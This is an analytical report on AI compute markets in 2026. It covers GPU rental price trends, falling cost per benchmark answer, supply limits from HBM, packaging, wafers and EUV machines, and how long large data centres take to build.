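In autumn 2026 a16z published Ornn's figures for the year so far, and two reports of them disagree. Asianet Newsable gives rises since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 143%, 111% and 54%. The second set probably measures how far rents were above where they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. Asianet Newsable puts that gap at 9% to 143%, which exactly matches the other report's figures for the A100 and the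 H200. So the H200's rise since January is probably 160%, though its price more than doubled on either figure.

Advertised and actual prices also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures from mid-October. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes warns that the two use different data and time windows. But there are good reasons to expect a gap:

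- Big customers negotiate discounts, and the transaction index gives more weight to high-volume rentals. The advertised median counts a small provider's listing as much as a large one's.
- An on-demand customer can leave at any time, so the provider has to charge for the hours when the chip may stand idle.
- Providers change their posted prices rarely. SemiAnalysis explains that they usually hold the price fixed and let the share of chips in use vary, then raise or cut it in one step.

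Posted prices are therefore slow to reflect a shortage or a glut. In a severe shortage, customers may not be able to buy at the posted price at all. Early in 2026, on-demand chips of every type were sold out, and some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot access to B200s at Amazon's cloud.

Renters could avoid part of the increase by switching from H100s to B200s. A B200 is rated at about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. At Silicon Data's prices, an H100's worth of computing cost just under $2 an hour on either chip in January. By August it cost nearly $3 on an H100 but only $2.20 to $2.32 on a B200. Customers who could find B200s and switched to them paid perhaps 10–20% more for the same computing power, instead of about 50% more.

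Companies that own their chips were also largely shielded from the rise in rents. The one-gigawatt Blackwell data centre described earlier costs its owner around $1.70 to $2.00 per chip-hour, far less than a B200 rented for in August. Much of the rise in rents was therefore extra profit for owners who already had working chips. Someone building a new cluster in 2026 faced higher server prices and so kept less of that profit.

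### Rents soften in late November

On 20 October, Elon Musk told SpaceX investors that every hyperscaler and dozens of smaller companies were pursuing the company to rent more compute (Waters, 2026, *The Pump Before the Dump*). Five weeks later, according to Sen, SpaceX cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12 and was offering H200s for early 2027 at around $5, about 23% below Ornn's price.

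The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews's summary of that reporting, server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. An executive at a company that runs AI models for others said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, head of Featherless AI, had just agreed three- to five-year leases on two Blackwell chips at up to 20% below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

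Public indices moved much less. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, then recovered slightly. If the price was about 120% above its January level before the fall, it was still roughly double that level afterwards. On 3 December TechCrunch reported that SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all saw fairly steady rental prices, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. However, those indices mostly cover neoclouds, and hyperscalers account for most GPU demand.

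Prices in private deals can fall by more than the indices for ordinary reasons. A multi-year rent depends on what both sides expect in later years, when newer chips will be competing. Suppose an hour costs $5 today and the customer expects it to cost $2.75 in the second and third years. A fair three-year price is then about $3.50, which is 30% below the current rate, even though that rate hasn't changed. SpaceX's asking price had also been high. The cut brought its price for small customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google had been getting, but that price was still about twice what Silicon Data had reported for a B200 in August.

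One explanation for the softening is weaker demand. World Journal cites measures from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many AI models, and the payments company Ramp, showing that spending on AI had stalled because usage did not grow in line with the fall in the price of tokens, the short fragments of text by which providers charge. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was growing about fourfold a year. A general fall in demand should also have cut on-demand prices sharply, because those customers can leave immediately, but the B200's price fell only modestly.

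Tighter credit seems a better explanation for the unsold servers. Neoclouds buy many of the servers, and Waters reports that CoreWeave's 2031 bonds were yielding about 18%. A neocloud that can't borrow cheaply buys fewer servers, and one that is short of cash may rent out its existing servers at a discount. Discounts would lower rents at first, but rents would eventually rise because fewer servers bought now means less compute to rent in 2027.

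Export rules could produce a similar surplus. If tighter US controls stop servers from reaching customers in Asia, sellers will have to find buyers elsewhere, and TrendForce has named such rules as a risk to memory demand. Waters mentions a Bloomberg report that banned Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, which could bring stricter enforcement. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that export rules moved prices in November is circumstantial.

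The best-documented cause is customers giving up capacity they had rented. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. Brokers told The Information that some AI companies, including a well-known startup with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue, regretted renting so much and were reselling the spare capacity. An H200 has about the same peak computing power as an H100, so Anthropic's 50,000 equal only about 2.5% of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter. But 50,000 chips is a lot for the short-term rental market, where even 64 H100s had been hard to find in the spring.

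Returned chips and lower expectations for future rents, with some pressure from credit, account for most of the price changes. They would explain why prices for long leases and SpaceX's prices fell sharply while the indices barely moved. This explanation rests on a few weeks of data and a handful of named deals, and a real drop in demand could have much the same effect on prices at first. A further fall in on-demand prices over the winter, across both old and new chips, would point to weaker demand.

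### What an answer costs

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to a summary of Epoch AI's research in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. For each date and score, the researchers found the cheapest model that could reach that score and multiplied its prices by the tokens it used. The result includes the full cost of any long reasoning a model does before it answers.

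Their clearest example uses GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the 75% is adjusted for guessing, so it corresponds to answering 81.25% of questions correctly.

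This can happen while chips get more expensive to rent, because the cost of an answer also depends on how many answers a chip produces:

cost per answer = rent per chip-hour / answers per chip-hour

Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs a model that produces a million tokens an hour. If each answer takes 4,000 tokens, the chip produces 250 answers an hour at 0.8 cents each. A year later, the same chip rents for $3 an hour. By then a much smaller model is just as good, and better software lets the chip serve more users at once, so it produces ten million tokens an hour. The new model also needs only 2,000 tokens per answer, so the chip produces 5,000 answers an hour at 0.06 cents each. Each answer costs about one-thirteenth as much as before, even though the chip's rent has risen by half.

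If the cost of an answer falls 13-fold a year, it offsets a doubling of rents in a little over three months, and would offset even the H200's 160% rise in less than five. This takes longer for older capabilities, because their costs fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given score, but only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. At that slower rate, offsetting a doubling of rents takes more than five months.

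Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes it to hardware, economic and algorithmic causes. It also cites findings of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another. Epoch AI's figures range from 7–10-fold for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. A factor of 13 a year is a reasonable middle estimate for tests like these, but the rate for real work could be quite different.

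The 13-fold estimate is more favorable than most users' experience. Developers may train models on material close to the tests, which could inflate their scores. The estimate also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, and few do. It tracks the prices AI companies charge, which can fall because competition reduces profits or investors cover losses. Those price cuts can't continue for long, though gains from better software and smaller models last.

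People who always want the best model may not see their bills fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that AI progress will increasingly come from letting models think for longer, which costs more every time someone uses them. It agrees that these costs can be significant at first but argues that they probably won't last, because the price of reaching any given level of capability drops quickly. Ord and the paper can both be right, since each new level starts out expensive. Companies that want to train larger models also need more computing power than before, so higher hardware prices affect them directly.

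Cheaper answers may even have helped push rents up. In the example above, the chip's earnings rise from $2 to $3 an hour over a year because customers buy 20 times as many answers at a thirteenth of the price. As long as usage grows faster than the price falls, each hour on a chip becomes more valuable and owners can charge more for it. If customers had bought only ten times as many answers, revenue would have dropped by about a quarter, and either rents would have had to fall or some chips would have stood idle. The reports of stalled AI spending in early December therefore matter more for future rents than one company's price cut.

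## Which parts limit how many AI chips can be made?

The scarcest of an AI chip's three main inputs (processor dies, HBM and packaging) sets how many chips factories can make. As a formula:

chips made = the smallest of (dies / dies per chip), (HBM stacks / stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity / capacity per chip)

In an example with invented numbers, each chip uses 2 dies, 8 HBM stacks and one-fifteenth of a packaging wafer, the disc on which the factory joins the parts together. In one month, factories make 3 million dies, 8 million stacks and 80,000 packaging wafers. That is enough dies for 1.5 million chips, enough packaging for 1.2 million and enough memory for 1 million, so output is 1 million. If TSMC doubled its output of dies, chip output would stay at 1 million and 4 million dies would be left over. If memory makers raised HBM output by 50%, there would be enough memory for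 1.5 million chips, but packaging would limit output to 1.2 million.

Packaging defects also limit output, because the factory has to scrap the die and the memory already attached. Raising the packaging success rate from 90% to 98% would yield 9% more chips from the same supply of HBM, so better packaging can ease a memory shortage.

### How much of each part AI uses

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. "Advanced" here means the manufacturing processes called 3, 4 and 5 nanometre (nm), where a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. A revised and more detailed model gives slightly lower shares:

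| Part | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (by value) | about 90% | 46% | 69% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced wafers | about 10% | 5% | 7% |

No company publishes these shares, so Epoch AI estimates them. It starts with its estimates of each designer's chip sales, then adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold, including 600,000 to 700,000 Nvidia H20s that US export rules stranded in April 2025. It assigns each part to the time when the factory used it, about ten weeks before sale for dies (the earlier version assumed sixteen) and eight for memory and packaging. Finally, it uses die sizes, memory per chip and defect rates to convert the number of chips into wafers and dollars' worth of HBM.

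The supply estimates are rougher. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price (about $20,000 at 3 nm), then scales up the result because TSMC has roughly 90% of world capacity. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. For HBM, it divides the revenue of SK hynix or Micron by that company's estimated market share. It runs the whole calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

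Other analysts' estimates are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, one point below Epoch AI's figure. The largest gap is for Google's packaging wafers in 2025, which JP Morgan put at 96,000 and Epoch AI at 81,000, possibly because JP Morgan included other customers of Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips. The annual shares are therefore probably right to within several points, but quarterly shares are less reliable.

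In 2025, AI chip designers had much more room to take wafers from other buyers than to take HBM. If the four designers had bought every HBM stack that went to somebody else, they could have made only 11% more chips. They could have obtained enough wafers to double their output by taking 11% of what everyone else was using, mostly for phones, PCs and networking chips. Epoch AI calls wafers a "softer constraint" because a designer with enough money could outbid other customers without waiting for a new factory.

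However, a high share doesn't prove that a part is scarce. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM, so their share would be close to 100% even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by sales, so its figures would leave out unsold stacks. Better evidence is that SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and their lithography machines.

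Wafers could still have been scarce despite the low share. On a call in October 2025, TSMC's managers described its capacity for AI as very tight in both wafers and packaging, according to VectorShift's summary. TSMC's lines were busy with other customers' orders, and displacing those orders takes time as well as money.

### How the shortage has moved

Packaging was the first bottleneck. At the end of 2023, TSMC could process about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. By the end of 2025, TSMC had raised capacity to 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, nearly five times the 2023 level, and the four designers' share had dropped to around 85%.

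HBM became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. Through 2024, the four designers used only about two-thirds of the world's HBM supply, partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024. The controls then left more HBM for American designers, but their newer chips needed far more of it. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in a year when the total market doubled. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers were using about 97% of the world's supply.

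Advanced wafers also became scarce in 2026. TrendForce attributed the shortage to too many products needing the same process at once, as UDN reported in April in *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*. AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm within about a year, while most phone and PC processors had not yet moved from 3 nm to 2 nm. Samsung and Intel lagged at 3 nm, and designers choose their manufacturer one to three years ahead, so nearly all of this demand fell on TSMC. According to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, TSMC had turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips by early 2026.

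The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. AI's 10% share in 2025 isn't directly comparable because it also covers the 4 and 5 nm processes, which then made most AI chips, so the number of wafers is a fairer comparison. Sohail's (2026) *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* reports that TSMC's 3 nm output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026. At that rate, 60% is about 1.3 million wafers a year, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 advanced wafers of all kinds in 2025. SemiAnalysis' figure is broader because it includes all AI-related wafers. Even so, AI's use of wafers has clearly grown several times faster than the supply, since 3 nm output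 in June was only about a third higher than Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025.

Wafers meant for phones have filled much of the gap. Expensive memory weakened phone sales, so TSMC could give the spare wafers to AI customers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers meant for phones would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. This can't go on for long, because once AI takes 86% of 3 nm output, taking all the rest would increase its wafer supply by only 16%. Wafers would then limit AI chip production nearly as much as HBM did in 2025.

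Most of TSMC's new 3 nm capacity is not due until the second half of 2027 or later. Its second Arizona factory should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and factories in Japan and Tainan should follow in 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, its managers said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which should move some phone processors from 3 nm to 2 nm.

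Packaging is also still in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported an eight-month lead time for packaging equipment. That is long for packaging but shorter than the two to three years it takes to build a wafer factory. Expanding packaging is also cheaper, since packaging, testing and mask-making together get 10–20% of TSMC's 2026 investment budget of $60–64 billion, while advanced wafer processes get 70–80%. In April, TrendForce expected TSMC to expand its CoWoS capacity by more than 60% in 2027 and the shortage to ease slightly. Customers can also use packaging firms such as Amkor and SPIL, or Intel's EMIB, which is similar to CoWoS.

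Larger chips will use some of the new packaging capacity. Manufacturers measure a package in multiples of the reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks (周, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). The largest packages will then each take up about two and a half times as much area as today's.

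In mid-September 2026, 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*), and so was HBM. The minimum rule, under which only one part limits output at a time, applies to each chip designer separately because suppliers divide their output among customers in advance, so the limiting part can differ between designers. TrendForce says that Nvidia anticipated the shortage and booked wafers, packaging, HBM and special glass cloth early. Google and others secured only some of the parts they needed, and the missing ones held back their products.

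Memory now seems to be the main limit for Nvidia, since it has been considering new chips with less HBM. For Broadcom, the main limit seems to be wafers. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*, from 4 December, also lists optical components and printed circuit boards among the company's constraints, and a shortage of either can delay products even when the silicon is ready. Across the industry, memory looks likely to remain the main limit in 2027, with 3 nm wafers close behind. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50–60% that year, a little slower than CoWoS capacity.

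### The machines that only ASML makes

All of these wafers depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of tin, which then give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and very precise mirrors focus that light onto the wafer. A machine costs $300–400 million. ASML builds it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, and reassembles and tests it there, which takes many months.

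One attempt to turn ASML's output into a limit on AI comes from Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, reasons in gigawatts of data centre capacity:

1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM.
2. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
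3. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it manages about 590,000 exposures a year. A gigawatt a year therefore needs about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
4. The world has 250 to 300 machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, which brings the total to about 700.
5. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

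The arithmetic is sound, but changing some of the assumptions would raise or lower the limit a lot. Patel notes that AI will not get every machine. If phones, PCs and ordinary servers kept half of them, the limit would be 100 gigawatts. The figure of 700 machines is also for the end of 2030, and machines that arrive during 2030 will contribute little that year. If AI got all of the roughly 610 machines that ASML should have delivered by the end of 2029, the limit would be about 175 gigawatts.

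On the other hand, Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the machines. ASML's machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models, and the company is working on doubling the power of the light source. If the average machine exposed 50% more wafers per hour, the limit would also rise by 50%, to 300 gigawatts.

ASML might also build more machines than Patel expects. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, ASML wanted in 2022 to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, which is more than Patel expects it to make in 2026. This suggests that weak orders held it back as much as technical difficulty did. Patel agrees that ASML and its suppliers have not tried very hard to expand, because few of them believe in demand on the scale AI companies describe. But a late expansion wouldn't help much, since most of the machines in use in 2030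 will be older. If ASML made 200 machines in each of 2029 and 2030, the total would reach about 900 and the limit about 260 gigawatts.

Another calculation suggests that wafer factories will limit production long before lithography machines do. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million 3 nm wafers, or about 920,000 a month. That is more than five times TSMC's 3 nm output in June 2026. Chipmakers would have to build factories for those wafers, and for the DRAM to match, before a shortage of EUV machines could stop AI companies from reaching 200 gigawatts a year.

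TSMC's managers said in July that they foresaw no bottlenecks to their expansion plans, because they work with their equipment suppliers well in advance. Patel expects ASML to become the main constraint only in 2028 or 2029. The two views are compatible, since TSMC was talking about its own plans, which are much smaller than what the AI companies want. The lithography limit matters most if chipmakers decide to build far more factories, because ASML would then need several years' notice. There is a strong incentive to give that notice, since the three and a half machines that support a gigawatt of data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel estimates that the data centre costs about $50 billion.

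### Making more chips from the same parts

Chip designers can respond to a shortage by using less of the scarce part in each chip. Nvidia has been considering this for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin due in 2027. Until mid-2026 it planned to use HBM4e, the newest generation of HBM, in stacks of 12 DRAM layers. In August, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia had begun evaluating 8-layer stacks, as well as the older HBM4 at either height. *Nvidia Weighs Radical Idea* (Liu and Liu) reported that Nvidia had tested at least three versions of the chip. By September Nvidia was reportedly leaning towards 8 layers (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*), but in late October reports still said it was considering the change.

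TrendForce gives two reasons. The general DRAM shortage limits how many wafers memory makers can devote to HBM in 2027, and it isn't certain when they will be able to produce 12-layer HBM4e in volume.

Going from 12 DRAM layers to 8 cuts the memory on each chip by a third, so the same supply of layers covers up to 50% more chips (12 / 8 = 1.5). Making all of those chips would also take 50% more processor dies and packaging. In the invented example at the start, this change would raise the number of chips that HBM could cover from 1 million to 1.5 million, but packaging would still limit output to 1.2 million. Since 3 nm wafers are also scarce, Nvidia would probably get much less than 50% more chips, and data centres would need more power to run the extra ones.

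Cutting the memory on each chip by a third would cut its memory cost by less than a third. IT之家 reports that 8-layer stacks should cost 10–20% more per gigabit than 12-layer ones in 2027, because the base die under each stack costs the same however many layers are above it. Two-thirds of the memory at that price would cost 73–80% as much as the original, so Nvidia would save 20–27% on each chip's memory.

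With less memory per chip, customers lose capacity but not speed, because the speed of an HBM stack depends mainly on its connections to the processor and how fast they run. TrendForce says that Nvidia's main aim for Rubin Ultra is to raise that speed. A delay to HBM4e is a bigger threat to this aim, since each connection could carry 14–16 gigabits a second with HBM4e but only 11–12 with HBM4. If Nvidia made 50% more chips with a third less memory each, the chips would hold the same amount of data in total but have 50% more computing power and memory bandwidth. That would help with work limited by computing power or bandwidth. It would do little for tasks that fill the memory, such as serving many long conversations at once, though software can move some of that data to ordinary DRAM.

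Ordinary DRAM is scarce too, and designers have been using less of it. Nvidia halved the low-power memory on its next Vera Rubin modules, which combine Rubin chips with CPUs, because it expects the supply to stay short through 2027. Cloud companies and server makers fitted less memory to their servers in the first half of 2026, and several cloud companies are considering using less HBM in the AI chips they design. By Patel's figures, DRAM accounts for around 40% of the EUV exposures needed to make a gigawatt of chips, so cutting all of that memory by a third would reduce the number of EUV machines needed by about 13%.

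A more drastic option is to replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which gives three to four times as many bits per wafer. Patel thinks it would work badly because a processor has limited edge space for connecting memory. An HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second through about 13 millimetres of edge, while ordinary DDR5 in the same space moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less. The processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Slower chips could still suit less urgent jobs, but Patel argues that the customers who pay most want fast answers.

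Designers could also go back to older processes such as 7 nm, for which factories already exist. Patel is sceptical here too, and notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, a much larger gain than their computing power would suggest. However, both generations use closely related 4 nm processes, so the gain came almost entirely from better design, memory and networking. Some of it should carry over to new 7 nm chips. These would need more power and packaging for the same work, because each die would do less, but they would be a real alternative if 3 nm wafers stayed scarce for years.

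## How quickly can data centres and their power supply be built?

Finished AI chips need a building with power and cooling before anyone can use them. The largest US campuses take one to 3.6 years to go from the first construction work to one gigawatt of capacity, according to satellite and permit data from Epoch AI. Developers usually spend a long time securing land, permits and power before construction starts. A data centre can take more than four years to deliver from the purchase of the land, according to the SemiAnalysis analysis *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

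### The stages of a large project

A developer starts by securing land, often in several places, since it can't know which site will get power and permits soonest. It then needs electricity, from the local utility or its own generators, and approvals from the local government. A site that burns gas usually needs an air quality permit as well. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as speculative until it has at least two of land, power and permits, and preferably all three.

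Once work starts, crews clear the ground, pour the foundations and put up the frame, walls and roof. Electricians then install transformers, which change the voltage of the incoming power, and switchgear, which directs the power and cuts it off when something fails. Pipefitters connect the cooling system, and technicians bring in the racks of chips, wire them together and test everything.

The sources for these typical US times vary in quality. The grid figures come from pv magazine's *U.S. data center pipeline growth slows as grid constraints mount* (2026) and Knuhtsen and colleagues, the permit time comes from Deloitte, and the construction time comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The fit-out time is Epoch AI's default assumption. The transformer and switchgear figures are the least reliable; they come from a vendor's blog, Introl's *US Data Center Construction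 Drops for First Time Since 2020*.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Permits | months to more than two years |
| Grid connection | can exceed five years; 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Delivery of a large transformer | 128–144 weeks |
| Delivery of switchgear | 45–80 weeks |
| Construction | 12–18 months |
| Fit-out after the roof is finished | about 5 months |

Many of these steps overlap, so the total is much less than their sum. The slowest chain of steps decides when the site can start:

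time to first operation = the longer of (time to get power and electrical equipment) and (time to build and fit out)

Suppose a building takes 17 months to construct and fit out, while its transformer takes 31 months to arrive. If the developer orders the transformer on the day work begins, the finished building will be without power for 14 months. Constructing the building faster would only lengthen the wait. Ordering the transformer 14 months earlier would eliminate the wait, which is why large cloud companies now order this equipment while still planning the site.

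Even when the power is ready, fit-out often takes longer than developers expect. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the neocloud Nebius the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site within four months. The shell went up very fast, but some equipment arrived late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer. In September an executive said that the full building was nearly ready, but a satellite image from mid-December showed crews still installing the cooling units for its second half. At the end of 2025 the site had about 25 megawatts running, while Nebius had expected 100. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished the building in January or February 2026, ten or eleven months after the promise, which they still call very fast for the industry.

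New chips can also delay a data centre that is already under construction. Core Scientific, which was building a site in Denton, Texas, for the neocloud CoreWeave, blamed part of its delay on having to redesign the infrastructure for Nvidia's GB200. Permits and bad weather also delayed the project.

### How long gigawatt sites take

Epoch AI records three dates for each site. The first is the start of construction, when satellite images or permits first show work on the land. The second is first operation, the earliest sign that the site is using power, which Epoch AI places 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The third is when the whole facility can draw one gigawatt, of which the computing equipment gets perhaps 0.7 gigawatts and cooling and other overheads use the rest.

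The range of one to 3.6 years probably understates how long a typical project takes. It excludes the years a developer may spend getting land and power, and Epoch AI tracks only some of the largest and best-funded US sites. Some of its one-gigawatt dates were also projections when it compiled them. Its capacity estimates rely partly on the cooling equipment visible from above, and could be off by a factor of two in either direction. But in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact.

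The same method applies to the sites under construction for OpenAI's Stargate programme. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven of them in April, with a combined capacity of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. The table leaves out the smallest, in Ohio.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Projected completion | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | on-site gas and grid |
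| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | on-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | on-site, type unknown |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | on-site gas |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | grid |

Abilene had about half its capacity running roughly two years after work began. Epoch AI projected about three years from start to full capacity for each of the other five sites. Only Abilene had any capacity running in April, so most of these dates are forecasts for sites still in early construction.

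### Were half of the data centres planned for 2026 late?

In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the large data centre capacity due that year would be late. Sightline tracks 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, and checks each one for construction, permits and a power connection. At least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects were due in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Utility Dive (2026). The other 11 gigawatts had only been announced, and a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and developers had quietly changed the dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

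The 16 gigawatts were a worldwide figure (Latitude Media, 2026). For the US alone, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report about 12 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. News sites then turned this into a claim that half of US data centres faced delay or cancellation. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026), for example, presented the global total as an American one. Sightline had counted only nine cancelled projects. In July the energy research firm Currence published a report with the same figures as Sightline's in February, and *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) covered it as news.

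SynMax assessed sites where work had already begun by comparing milestones visible in satellite images, such as land clearing and foundations, with permits, company statements and interviews. The Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of the sites would miss their target dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026). At the Shackelford County site, which Oracle was due to receive in the second half of 2026, images from early April showed six cleared plots and real building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all denied that their projects were late.

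Some of that disagreement is about what counts as delivery. The late 2026 date at Shackelford County was for the developer to hand over the first finished building, before Oracle had installed and started the computers. The developer can meet that date while the whole campus is still two years from completion.

SemiAnalysis replied in June that such counts treat speculative announcements as real projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Texas that was supposed to have 300 megawatts running in 2026. They found no sign of building work in satellite images, and the company's website had little more than a contact button. A count based on announcements would record Data City as delayed, though a careful forecaster would not have expected any capacity from it in 2026.

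For its forecast, SemiAnalysis tracks individual sites through local filings and satellite images, and leaves out projects that seem unlikely. Over six months, its forecast of year-end 2026 capacity changed by about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation (buildings that developers lease to others). SemiAnalysis also reports that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction on their own sites, more than Sightline had counted for everyone.

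Sightline's own numbers support that last objection. If only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction early in the year, and building takes at least 12 months, then about 69% should have been late. But Sightline predicted that only 30–50% would be late, so 8 to 11 gigawatts would arrive on time. At least 3 of those gigawatts would have had to come from projects with no visible construction, so the count of sites under construction was probably too low.

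Even so, 8 to 11 gigawatts would have been a record, compared with the nearly 6 gigawatts that came online in 2025. Sightline told Axios that it expected 2026 to beat 2025. Despite headlines about cancellations, even the pessimists expected annual additions to grow by a third or more.

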